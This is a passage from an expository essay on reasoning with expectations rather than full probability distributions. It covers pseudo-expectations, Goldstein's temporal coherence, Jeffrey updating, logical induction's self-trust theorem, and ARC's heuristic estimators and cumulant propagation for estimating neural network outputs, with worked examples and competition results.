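n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)),

where c is a constant. For any fixed d, this is smaller than √n, but by less than any fixed power of n. The result does not depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but it applies only to sum-of-squares algorithms, and it leaves a narrow range of sizes just below √n undecided.

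For algorithms in general, hardness is still a conjecture. Exhaustive search can find a planted clique slightly larger than 2 log₂ n, but every known polynomial-time algorithm needs the clique to be at least some fixed fraction of √n. Kunisky and Mao improved the trade-off between that fraction and running time, finding cliques of about 0.33√n in roughly n^2.37 steps and cliques of about 0.076√n in roughly n^4.2 steps. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) builds public-key encryption on a strong form of the conjecture and a second assumption, about noisy linear equations.

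### Are these beliefs?

The estimates in the clique problem look a lot like beliefs. They start from a prior, change with the evidence, go to zero when the observer can see that they should be zero, and are right on average. An investigator who had time to interview only some of the million people could sensibly use the estimates to decide whom to see first.

Pseudo-expectations can also produce good answers without anyone finding a distribution. *Robust statistics via Sum-of-Squares* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, describes how to estimate a mean when someone has corrupted a fraction ε of the data. The algorithm looks for a large subset of the points with provably bounded k-th moments. It finds only a pseudo-expectation over such subsets, and returns the subset's pseudo-expected mean as its estimate. The error is of order ε^(1 − 1/k), compared with √ε for methods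 that use only second moments. With 1% of the data corrupted and k = 4, and ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.1. The proof works because it uses only inequalities that pseudo-expectations obey, such as Ẽ[f²] ≥ Ẽ[f]², which follows from (f − Ẽ[f])² being a square.

Goemans and Williamson's method for Max-Cut uses degree-two beliefs and, for every graph, achieves on average at least about 87.8% of the best possible cut. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that guaranteeing any fixed higher percentage is NP-hard, a result listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can give a better worst-case guarantee on Max-Cut than degree-two beliefs allow.

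The case of the three signs, however, gives good reason to doubt Benavoli and colleagues' defence of the agent, which is that it cannot be blamed for losses it cannot foresee. There are only eight worlds to check, and any agent that can handle a four-by-four matrix can check them. The agent's −1/8 comes from the decision to stop at degree two, not from any real limit on its computing power.

The permitted beliefs also depend on the choice of certificate. In *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) replace sums of squares with a certificate that requires only linear programming. An agent using it can believe that two ordinary coins always land the same way while its beliefs rule out any common cause. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such oddities, including negative probabilities, to limited computation, and argue that quantum theory's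 paradoxes arise in the same way. But if two equally fast checks permit different beliefs, neither describes what every limited agent should think.

Barak hoped that in some settings sums of squares would capture the abilities of every efficient observer. The planted clique proof inspired a related idea, the *low-degree conjecture*. It said roughly that if simple statistics cannot distinguish a structured network from a random one, no efficient algorithm can, provided that the structure treats all points alike and survives some noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version for slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard one. Mao constructs networks in which every small set of links looks exactly like coin tosses, yet an algorithm that computes the rank of a matrix can recognise them in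 time proportional to the size of the input, even after a small fraction of the links have been randomised. Calibration against simple statistics therefore cannot guarantee that an observer has used everything it could have worked out, though the result does not make planted cliques any easier to find.

Passing the squares test is enough to justify using these numbers as bounds. From its three means alone, a degree-two agent can conclude that the expected sum of the products is at least −3/2. This bound is correct, although the true minimum is −1. The agent goes wrong only if it adopts −3/2 as its price. A price needs further support, such as the calibration Barak requires, and the three-sign example provides none. Barak thinks that a fuller theory of such computational probabilities "is still waiting to be discovered", and that it would go far beyond sums of squares.

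## How should an agent's present expectations relate to its future ones?

Coherence restricts only the prices an agent holds at a single moment. An agent could hold one set of prices today and a completely different set tomorrow, having learned nothing in between, and still be coherent on both days. Goldstein compares such an agent to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde.

Bayes' rule is the usual way to relate an agent's beliefs today to its beliefs tomorrow, but it needs probabilities conditional on whatever the agent learns. An agent that holds only means and covariances lacks most of these, and one that changes its mind by thinking for longer may have observed no event to condition on. Even when the agent has P(A | D), coherence today does not determine what it will think of A after it learns D, because P(A | D) is only today's fair price for a ticket on A that the seller refunds if D does not happen.

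### Preferences the agent knows it will have

Goldstein's condition concerns choices between uncertain penalties, which the agent pays in tickets for a lottery with a single prize so that changes in the value of money don't matter. The agent has a *sure preference* for penalty U over penalty V at a future time if it knows now, as a matter of logic, that it will not strictly prefer V to U at that time. Under the *temporal sure preference principle*, an agent with a sure preference for U should not strictly prefer V now. Goldstein does not require the agent to keep today's preferences tomorrow, because it may have an unexpected insight overnight, but this reason does not apply when the agent already knows what it will prefer.

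Let Eₜ[Z] be the expectation the agent will state for Z at time t, and let E without a subscript be its expectation today. Let F be any quantity whose value the agent will know by time t. When that time comes, Eₜ[Z] will be the agent's own choice under the squared-error penalty, so it will not prefer to have stated F. The principle therefore requires

E[(Z − Eₜ[Z])²] ≤ E[(Z − F)²].

Now let F be Eₜ[Z] + cK, where c is a small number and K is another quantity the agent will know by then. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is

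−2c E[(Z − Eₜ[Z])K] + c² E[K²].

If the first expectation were not zero, a small enough c of the right sign would make the total negative. So

E[(Z − Eₜ[Z])K] = 0.

Setting K = 1 gives E[Z] = E[Eₜ[Z]]: today's expectation of Z equals today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation.

Other choices of K rule out bad plans that satisfy this equation. An agent that intends never to change its estimate satisfies it trivially. But if K is a thermometer reading D, the condition requires Z and D to have zero covariance for such an agent, so an agent that thinks the thermometer is informative cannot plan to ignore it. An agent that expects to add random noise to its estimate also satisfies the equation. But its plan violates the condition when K is the later estimate, because the noise makes the error and the estimate negatively correlated.

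If the agent will have seen data D by time T, Goldstein shows that two relations hold:

Z = E_T[Z] + S and E_T[Z] = E_D[Z] + R.

E_D[Z] is the adjusted expectation, the best straight-line estimate of Z from the data D. S and R have mean zero today and are uncorrelated with each other and with D. The second relation follows from the first because S has mean zero and is uncorrelated with D, so Z and E_T[Z] have the same mean, the same covariance with D, and therefore the same best straight-line estimate from D. Goldstein (1997) develops a geometric interpretation of such results in *Prior inferences for posterior judgements*.

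In the greenhouse example, the variances of R and S add up to 0.8, the variance the thermometer left unexplained. After a reading of 13, the adjusted expectation is 12.4, but the agent might notice that the thermometer is hanging in the sun and settle on 11.9 instead, making R −0.5. The agent could not have predicted this correction from a straight-line rule, but it could have judged in advance how large such corrections tend to be.

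This also helps with the event that received a "probability" of −0.1. The adjusted expectation is today's forecast of a later opinion, and the agent does not have to adopt it. If the agent will eventually work out the true conditional probabilities, R will be 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 or 0.5, depending on the value of D. These outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the mean of R is zero, as the theorem requires.

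The same applies to ordinary conditioning, which agrees with adjusted expectation when the data form a partition. In that case, R has mean zero given each event in the partition. So P(A | D) is the probability the agent expects, on average, to give A if D happens, though it may end up giving A a different probability.

The principle does not require a list of worlds. Matthias Troffaes and Goldstein have restated it in terms of desirable gambles, which extends it to agents with separate buying and selling prices. One version of their framework uses random quantities as the basic objects instead of a set of worlds, and treats the agent's future beliefs as random quantities too.

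### Changing your mind without an observation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey further loosened the link between belief change and observation. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) explains his view and takes its title from it. In this view, an agent's probabilities must be coherent at every moment, but they can change without the agent becoming certain of any event.

Suppose an agent thinks rain last night and rain today are each 50% likely, and that one makes the other more likely. It glances at the garden path in poor light and becomes 60% confident that it rained last night. It would struggle to name anything it has learned with certainty that justifies exactly 60%. *Jeffrey updating* moves the probability of rain last night to 60% and leaves the probabilities conditional on it unchanged:

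| | Rain today | No rain today |
|---|---|---|
| Rain last night | 30% → 36% | 20% → 24% |
| No rain last night | 20% → 16% | 30% → 24% |

The probability of rain today rises from 50% to 52%. The formula for adjusted expectation gives the same answer if the agent replaces the observation with its new expectation for last night's indicator:

0.5 + (0.05/0.25) × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.52.

Goldstein and Shaw developed a general Bayes linear counterpart of Jeffrey's rule, for agents that have no full distribution.

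The order of Jeffrey updates can affect the final probabilities. If a forecast then makes the agent 60% confident of rain today, the same rule raises the probability of rain last night to 61.5%. If the forecast had come before the glance, the agent would have finished with 60% for last night and 61.5% for today. According to Demski, Jeffrey considered this a defect and preferred to record the strength of the evidence instead of the final probability. If the glance and the forecast each favour rain by 3 to 2, both probabilities end at 61.9% in either order. Goldstein and Shaw work out when the order of successive updates makes no difference in the Bayes linear case.

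Jeffrey also allowed an agent to revise its conditional probabilities. The standard sure-loss argument against this assumes that whoever bets against the agent knows how it will update. The argument therefore applies to an agent that can state its update rule in advance, but not to one that doesn't know how it would react to, say, a convincing proof that P = NP. Demski finds Jeffrey's view hard to motivate for ordinary evidence but natural for *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what the agent knows, because an agent often cannot anticipate the result of a computation before running it.

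An agent with this much freedom can still suffer a sure loss. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains on Sunday, and the agent prices it at 60 cents. A second ticket pays, on Saturday, whatever the agent's price for the first ticket is by then, and the agent prices this one at 50 cents. A customer sells the agent the first ticket and buys the second. On Saturday the agent pays out its current price for the first ticket, and the customer uses that money to buy the first ticket back. The agent has lost 10 cents, whatever Saturday's price turns out to be. If the second ticket cost more than the first, the customer would reverse the trades. The argument works for a ticket with any payoff, so it again gives E[Z] = E[Eₜ[Z]].

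Demski adds that opinions must eventually settle. If the agent's price for a ticket forever swings from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a customer can buy low and sell high without end. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that this won't happen. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, thinks these equally likely, and tosses a coin that is actually fair. Whenever heads and tails have come up equally often, the Bayesian is back at 50:50, and the next toss raises one hypothesis to 60%. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often. The Bayesian can reply that it gave a fair coin probability zero, but that doesn't stop its opinions from swinging when the coin is fair.

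Demski also proposes that the agent should obey Bayes' rule in expectation, meaning that if it is certain to learn whether D is true, its later probability for A should average P(A | D) in the cases where D is true. Demski does not prove this rule and suspects that it needs extra conditions. Goldstein derives a matching result for partitions from the preference principle.

### Should an agent trust its later opinions?

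A stronger demand, which philosophers call *Reflection*, is that an agent's present probabilities, on the supposition that it will later hold certain probabilities, should match those later ones. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) attributes to Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen the claim that rationality requires this, and gives an awkward example. You are sure that you could not drive safely after ten drinks, but also that after ten drinks you would be certain you could. Under Reflection, you should be certain now that you could drive safely after ten drinks.

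The temporal sure preference principle leads to the same bad advice, since you know which bets on your driving you will prefer. In his later slides, Goldstein calls the principle a weak condition that will often seem reasonable, but says it is not a requirement of rationality. Dr Jekyll can regard Mr Hyde's judgement as inferior without being inconsistent. The sure-loss argument has a similar limit, because it assumes that the agent will trade at whatever price it later considers fair. Someone who expects to be drunk can avoid such trades by leaving their wallet at home. Demski makes the same exception for a pill that scrambles beliefs, because the agent should trust the later results of a reasoning process it endorses, and the pill interrupts that process.

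*Logical induction*, a theory of how to price mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, provides a formal case in which the process is an algorithm. A *logical inductor* issues prices for logical sentences every day, and no efficiently computable trader can exploit them without limit, which would mean making unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. A *logically uncertain variable* is a formula that provably picks out one number, though the inductor may not know its value. Let X₁, X₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of such variables between 0 and 1, such as the outputs of a slow program on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let f(n) be a day later than n, where finding f(n) takes time at most polynomial in f(n). Then, as n grows,

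Eₙ[Xₙ] − Eₙ[E_f(n)[Xₙ]] → 0.

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, which it calculates from its prices for sentences such as "Xₙ is greater than 0.3". A further theorem covers the case where both terms are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on prices up to day f(n). The difference between today's expectations still goes to zero, so the later error is uncorrelated, in the limit, with any such weight, which the inductor will know by day f(n).

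The *self-trust* theorem uses a particular weight. For a sentence φₙ and a threshold p, let w be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, let it rise steadily to 1 as that price goes from p to p + δ, and let it stay at 1 above that. The theorem states that, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

Eₙ[indicator of φₙ × w] ≥ p × Eₙ[w].

In words, given that the inductor will later price a sentence above p, its present probability for the sentence is at least about p.

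The weight has to rise gradually because some sentences refer to their own prices. Let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so its present probability conditional on that price should be 0, but full Reflection would require it to be 0.5. The theorem avoids this contradiction by using a weight that changes too gradually to single out an exact price, which makes it weaker than full Reflection.

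These theorems are weaker than their names suggest. They give no bound on how large n must be, and they constrain long sequences of questions, so they do not guarantee a sensible answer to any one question on any one day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the result would still be a logical inductor. The theorems also do not guarantee that the later price will be right by day f(n). If the question is still too hard by then, the prices on both days may be the same reasonable guess. The theorems concern the prices the algorithm will produce if it runs as specified, so they give no reason to trust a machine that someone has tampered with.

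### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for a similar condition on an algorithm that estimates mathematical expressions. Most of them worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such algorithms to understand neural networks. A *heuristic estimator* G takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π about it, and returns a number G(Y | Π). It does not search for arguments itself.

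For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before doing any calculations, the agent estimates each digit at 4.5, so its estimate of Y is 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. *Iterated estimation* requires that

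G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is a subset of Π. After the first digit, the estimate of what the estimate will be after the second must be 90.5. *Error orthogonality* requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

for any expression X, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π. If this failed, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, and the estimator should already have done so. The subset condition is necessary. Let X be the first digit, let the inner estimates use no arguments, and let the outer one use the calculation of that digit. The outer estimate of the error is 90.5 − 90 = 0.5, the inner estimate of X is 4.5, and the product is 2.25. That is no fault in the estimator, because the outer estimate uses information the inner ones did not have.

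Both properties require G to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case that returns G(Y | Π′) whenever the expression has the form G(Y | Π). This would make the equation true without making any other estimate more sensible. The properties also help little in designing G, because even the simplest equation they imply contains G's own code.

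Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an average over a known distribution of expressions. An estimate f(Y) is *accurate* with respect to a predictor K if

E[(Y − f(Y))K] = 0

over that distribution. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ has the right mean, and its error, 2c₁, is uncorrelated with the estimate itself. But E[2c₁ × c₁] = 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding 2c₁ would improve it. Linear regression, which is the calculation behind adjusted expectation, is accurate with respect to every predictor it uses. The calibration that Barak asks of an observer looking for a hidden clique is a condition of the same kind, averaged over random networks.

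The regression is hard to compute. One test problem was to find the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. The answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. There are 3 such pairings for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. Some large partial sums are easy to compute, so they make natural predictors. But combining two of them by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. They conjecture that no efficient method, whether or not it uses regression, can merge the two predictors accurately. Random sampling gives an approximate answer, but the number of samples needed can become exponential when two predictors are almost identical.

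The second problem was estimating the *permanent* of a matrix, which adds up the products obtained by taking one entry from each row and column. Three rough estimates use only the row totals, only the column totals, or only the grand total. The regression that combines them is easy to compute but can give absurd answers. For a 3 × 3 matrix with one entry equal to 1 and eight equal to 0, the row and column estimates are 0. The grand-total estimate is positive, but the regression gives it a negative coefficient, so the combined estimate is negative even though no product of these entries can be negative. For matrices without negative entries, a natural alternative is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the grand-total estimate. The result is never negative when it is defined, but it fails the accuracy conditions.

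Christiano and colleagues reject accuracy for these reasons, and because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. The last objection matters most for an expectations-first agent, since measuring accuracy again requires a full distribution, this time over problems. They have not found a replacement that satisfies them. ARC reported in 2024 that it had mostly moved on to modelling the statistics of neural networks' internal activations.

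### What counts as new information

The same equation recurs in these approaches. It sets to zero the expected product of the error in a later estimate and something the agent will know by then. An agent can state this equation with expectations for only a few quantities and products, including its own later estimates. Jeffrey's agent has a full distribution at every moment, but the sure-loss argument about its later prices does not use that distribution. The four approaches differ in what they allow to happen between the earlier and later estimates.

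| | What can change the estimate | What the later error must be uncorrelated with |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal coherence | Specified data, and any other evidence or insight | Anything the agent will know by then |
| Radical probabilism | Any shift in opinion, with or without an observed event | A constant and, in Demski's proposal, whether a specified event happened |
| Logical induction | New proofs and more computation | Weights that depend continuously on prices, in the limit |
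| Heuristic estimators | Arguments that someone supplies | Estimates based on some or all of those arguments |

The last row leaves out who chose the arguments. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they sum to 60. Someone who wanted a high estimate could supply only those nine calculations. An estimator that took them at face value would use 4.5 for each of the other eleven digits and return 109.5, although the true total is 78. Every calculation is correct, but iterated estimation still requires the estimator to have predicted no change from 90. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect such selection or whether a separate test should reject the arguments as poor. Under Goldstein's principle, the agent's later expectation takes into account both the digits and who picked them, so an agent that knows about the selection in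 advance has no reason to expect its estimate to rise.

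## How far can estimation go by tracking means, covariances and higher moments?

An agent that knows only E[X] and E[Y] can coherently give E[XY] a wide range of values. In practice, people often multiply the two expectations and revise the answer if they later notice a connection between X and Y. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this default the *presumption of independence*. Their paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposed the heuristic estimators of the previous section as a way to make such reasoning precise. The same default lets an algorithm estimate a neural network's average output from a list of means, covariances and higher moments, without running the network on any input.

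### Counting pairs of primes

Suppose someone wants to know how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in this range is prime with probability 0.0785. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 0.0785², which gives about 6,162 pairs.

But the two events are connected. If x is a prime above 2, then x and x + 2 are both odd, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, while a random number does so two thirds of the time, and the estimate falls by a quarter. Larger primes give smaller corrections of the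 same kind.

| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the share of primes | 6,162 |
| Division by 2 | 12,324 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Division by every prime | 8,136 |
| *Actual number* | *8,169* |

The final estimate is very good, but the first correction roughly doubled the error. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every valid argument to improve an estimate.

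The default can also fail completely. For pairs of primes x and x + 1, it again gives an estimate of about 6,162, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. If one also presumes that different pairs are independent, the same reasoning gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues accept that these probabilities cover only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the risk that someone has overlooked an argument. This makes them poor odds to bet at. But they are much easier to find than proofs, because a proof has to rule out every possible connection.

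Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator to be linear and to return the right value for constants. For any proof that X cannot be negative, there should be an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative. These requirements are close to Rougier's rules for expectations, except that the estimator has to respect a bound only when someone supplies a proof of it. Probabilities are the estimates of indicators, so the proposal is expectations-first. The estimator should also ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence when no argument points to a connection.

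Linearity alone rules out some natural estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint of the proven bounds on a quantity. If all anyone can prove about A and B is that each is 0 or 1, this estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted.

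### Cumulants

Covariance measures how far E[XY] is from E[X]E[Y]. *Cumulants* extend this idea to larger groups of quantities. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is

κ[X, Y, Z] = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])].

From the fourth order on, the definition also subtracts what lower orders already explain. For a quantity with mean 0, for instance, the fourth cumulant is E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]². In general, the expectation of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each term multiplies the groups' cumulants together. With two factors this gives

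E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The joint cumulant of several quantities is 0 if some of them are independent of the rest. Setting an unknown cumulant to 0 therefore extends the presumption of independence beyond pairs. Cumulants of third order and higher are also 0 for a joint normal distribution, so these cumulants measure how far the quantities are from being jointly normal.

*Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in the same paper, calculates the cumulants of each layer of a network from those of the layer before, starting with the inputs. At each step it drops the terms that add too little accuracy to justify the computation they require.

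### A network with three neurons

Suppose the input X to a neural network has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer has two neurons, A = max(X, 0) and B = max(−X, 0), and the second has one, C = max(A + B − 1, 0). Each neuron applies ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. The goal is to find E[C].

1. **First layer.** X is normal, so exact formulas are available. A and B each have mean 0.399. Their variances add up to 0.6817. They have a negative covariance because one is always 0 when the other is positive, and twice this covariance is −0.3183.
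2. **Weighted sum.** Let Z = A + B − 1. By linearity, its mean is −0.202 and its variance is 0.6817 − 0.3183 = 0.3634. The third-order cumulants of A and B similarly give Z a third cumulant of 0.218.
3. **ReLU.** To estimate E[max(Z, 0)], the algorithm first treats Z as normal, which gives 0.153. It then corrects for the third cumulant by adding one sixth of it times the third derivative of the normal answer with respect to the mean. This adds (0.218/6) × 0.348 ≈ 0.013.

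| What the calculation keeps | Estimate of E[C] |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, presuming A and B independent | 0.238 |
| Covariance as well | 0.153 |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.165 |
| Fourth cumulant as well | 0.158 |
| *True value* | *0.167* |

Including the covariance and the third cumulant brings the estimate close to the true value, but adding a fourth-order correction of the same kind makes the estimate worse.

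### Is the list a distribution?

Cumulant propagation stores a list of cumulants, each of which is a combination of expectations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) nevertheless describes the method as "propagating an approximate probability distribution through the model".

No distribution needs to correspond to the calculation. In the example, correcting for the third cumulant amounts to multiplying the normal density of Z by

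1 + 0.166(z³ − 3z),

where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean. At z = −2.5 this factor is about −0.35, so the corrected "density" is negative there, much as a pseudo-expectation can give an event a negative probability. Yet the corrected estimate of E[C] is closer to the truth than the one from the genuine normal distribution. An accurate estimate of one quantity does not require a coherent distribution over everything else.

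A defender of distributions can reply that the list alone would not have produced an estimate. Given only the mean and variance of Z, E[max(Z, 0)] could be anything from 0 to 0.217. (The upper limit holds because max(Z, 0) is half of Z + |Z|, and E|Z| is at most √E[Z²] ≈ 0.636.) The algorithm gets 0.153 by assuming that Z is normally distributed. Bayes linear analysis can find the best straight-line estimate without such an assumption, but here even the mean of the next layer depends on assuming normality.

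The method is probably best described as storing expectations and using the normal distribution as a default for whatever they don't determine. This default suits wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small, almost unrelated contributions, and such sums are close to normal.

### Faster than sampling in wide networks

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results, which gives a squared error proportional to 1/N. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with cumulant propagation, which takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over all inputs. The comparison used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, with random weights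 and normally distributed inputs.

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. A layer with 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones, so it matters a lot which ones the algorithm keeps. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, where n is the width of the network. Higher powers of this covariance are small when n is large, so for K = 2 the algorithm uses only the first power. A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network widens, so the algorithm treats it separately and more accurately. For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises the next order, which for K = 1 is the total variance.

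With these choices, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of variances and the extra number, the error stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

For third and higher orders, Wu and colleagues also found a more compact way to store the cumulants, which cuts running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer. For networks of fixed depth, they prove that the resulting algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of the width, n. The proof assumes that a polynomial replaces ReLU, and that ε² is at most of order 1/n² and at least some fixed power of 1/n. When ε² is larger, they prove only that cumulant propagation can match sampling.

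In their experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100 times, and some versions matched sampling's error with under 1/100 of the operations. With eight, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center says its programs often take longer to run than sampling because it made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware.

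Wu and colleagues also estimated the probabilities of rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the expected output was a probability. Sampling with N inputs is worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1/N. Third-order propagation, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples, had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, or roughly two in a million. It still beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

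This matters to ARC because ordinary training uses sampled inputs and may never sample a rare but dangerous event, in which case the network learns nothing about it. Training against a calculated expectation could still account for the event. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

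### The problem of depth

Each layer adds an approximation error that carries into later layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 4 to 32 layers would then multiply the bound on the third-order squared error by 8³ = 512, while sampling's error does not grow with depth.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd organised a competition in 2026 to find better algorithms. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers increased the width to 1,024 and halved the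 depth to 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), reports that a basic analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 size. The depth at which sampling caught up with the analytic method rose with width, from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

The census also describes an experiment in which another contestant gave an estimator the *true* means and covariances at every layer, along with each neuron's own third and fourth cumulants. It scored 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ on a measure that combines squared error with computation, where lower is better. That is better than 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, the best score left after the organisers removed two anomalous leading entries. Before the removal, the contestant had concluded that no method based on moments could reach the top of the leaderboard.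 A real method has to calculate the moments itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a moment method could have won. It suggests that the main difficulty at depth 32 is calculating the moments accurately, rather than a lack of information in them.

Cumulants did far better in the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2. In September 2026 the contestant 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, reported a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ from means and covariances alone. Adding third cumulants reduced it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and an approximation to the fourth cumulants that took little computation halved that error. After further cuts in computation, the score was about 200 times better than plain sampling's.

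These entries also show that the list is hard to shorten. The ReLU step uses only the third cumulants that involve one or two different neurons. But when 504aldo kept only those for the contributions of earlier layers, the squared error became about 45 times larger. Cumulants of three different neurons don't affect the next ReLU step, but the weighted sum after it mixes them into the ones that later ReLU steps use. An agent that keeps only the expectations it needs now may therefore be unable to work out the ones it needs later. In 504aldo's final version, third cumulants took up 95% of the computation.

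### Products with many factors

The same approach works for some problems unrelated to neural networks. One example is #3-SAT, the problem of counting the assignments of truth values that satisfy a logical formula made up of three-part clauses such as "A or B or C". If each clause has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the product of the clauses is 1 only when the whole formula is true. The average of this product over all assignments is therefore the share that satisfy the formula.

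Take the formula "(A or B or C) and (A or D or E)". Each clause is true for 7/8 of assignments, so the presumption of independence gives 49/64, or about 0.766. But both clauses contain A. If A is true, both hold, and if A is false, each holds with probability 3/4. The true share is therefore

½ + ½ × (3/4)² = 25/32 ≈ 0.781.

An algorithm that reads one clause at a time can get this right by storing only two numbers about the first clause. Let a be 1 if A is true and −1 if it is false. Averaged over B and C, the first clause has value 7/8 + a/8. The algorithm can then discard B and C because no later clause contains them. The second clause has the same value when averaged over D and E, so the average of the product is 49/64 + 1/64 = 25/32.

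The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls such methods *deduction–projection estimators*. A deduction step multiplies in the next factor exactly, and a projection step simplifies the result so that its description does not grow exponentially. Because the later factors are drawn at random from a known distribution, the algorithm can calculate which features of the product so far are likely to affect the final average most. For each of these features, it stores the expectation of the feature times the product so far.

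ARC reports that these estimators match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on random #3-SAT and on random halfspaces, where the task is to find the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of all k random planes through the origin. The estimators do less well on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. The projection step needs enough symmetry for the algorithm to find the important features quickly, and the symmetry of permanents does not quite fit the theory that ARC used for the other two problems. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated.

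### Can calculation always match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks these successes are instances of a general rule. Under its *matching sampling principle*, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025), every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, provided it is not much longer than the network's list of parameters. An explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, so ARC measures accuracy over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

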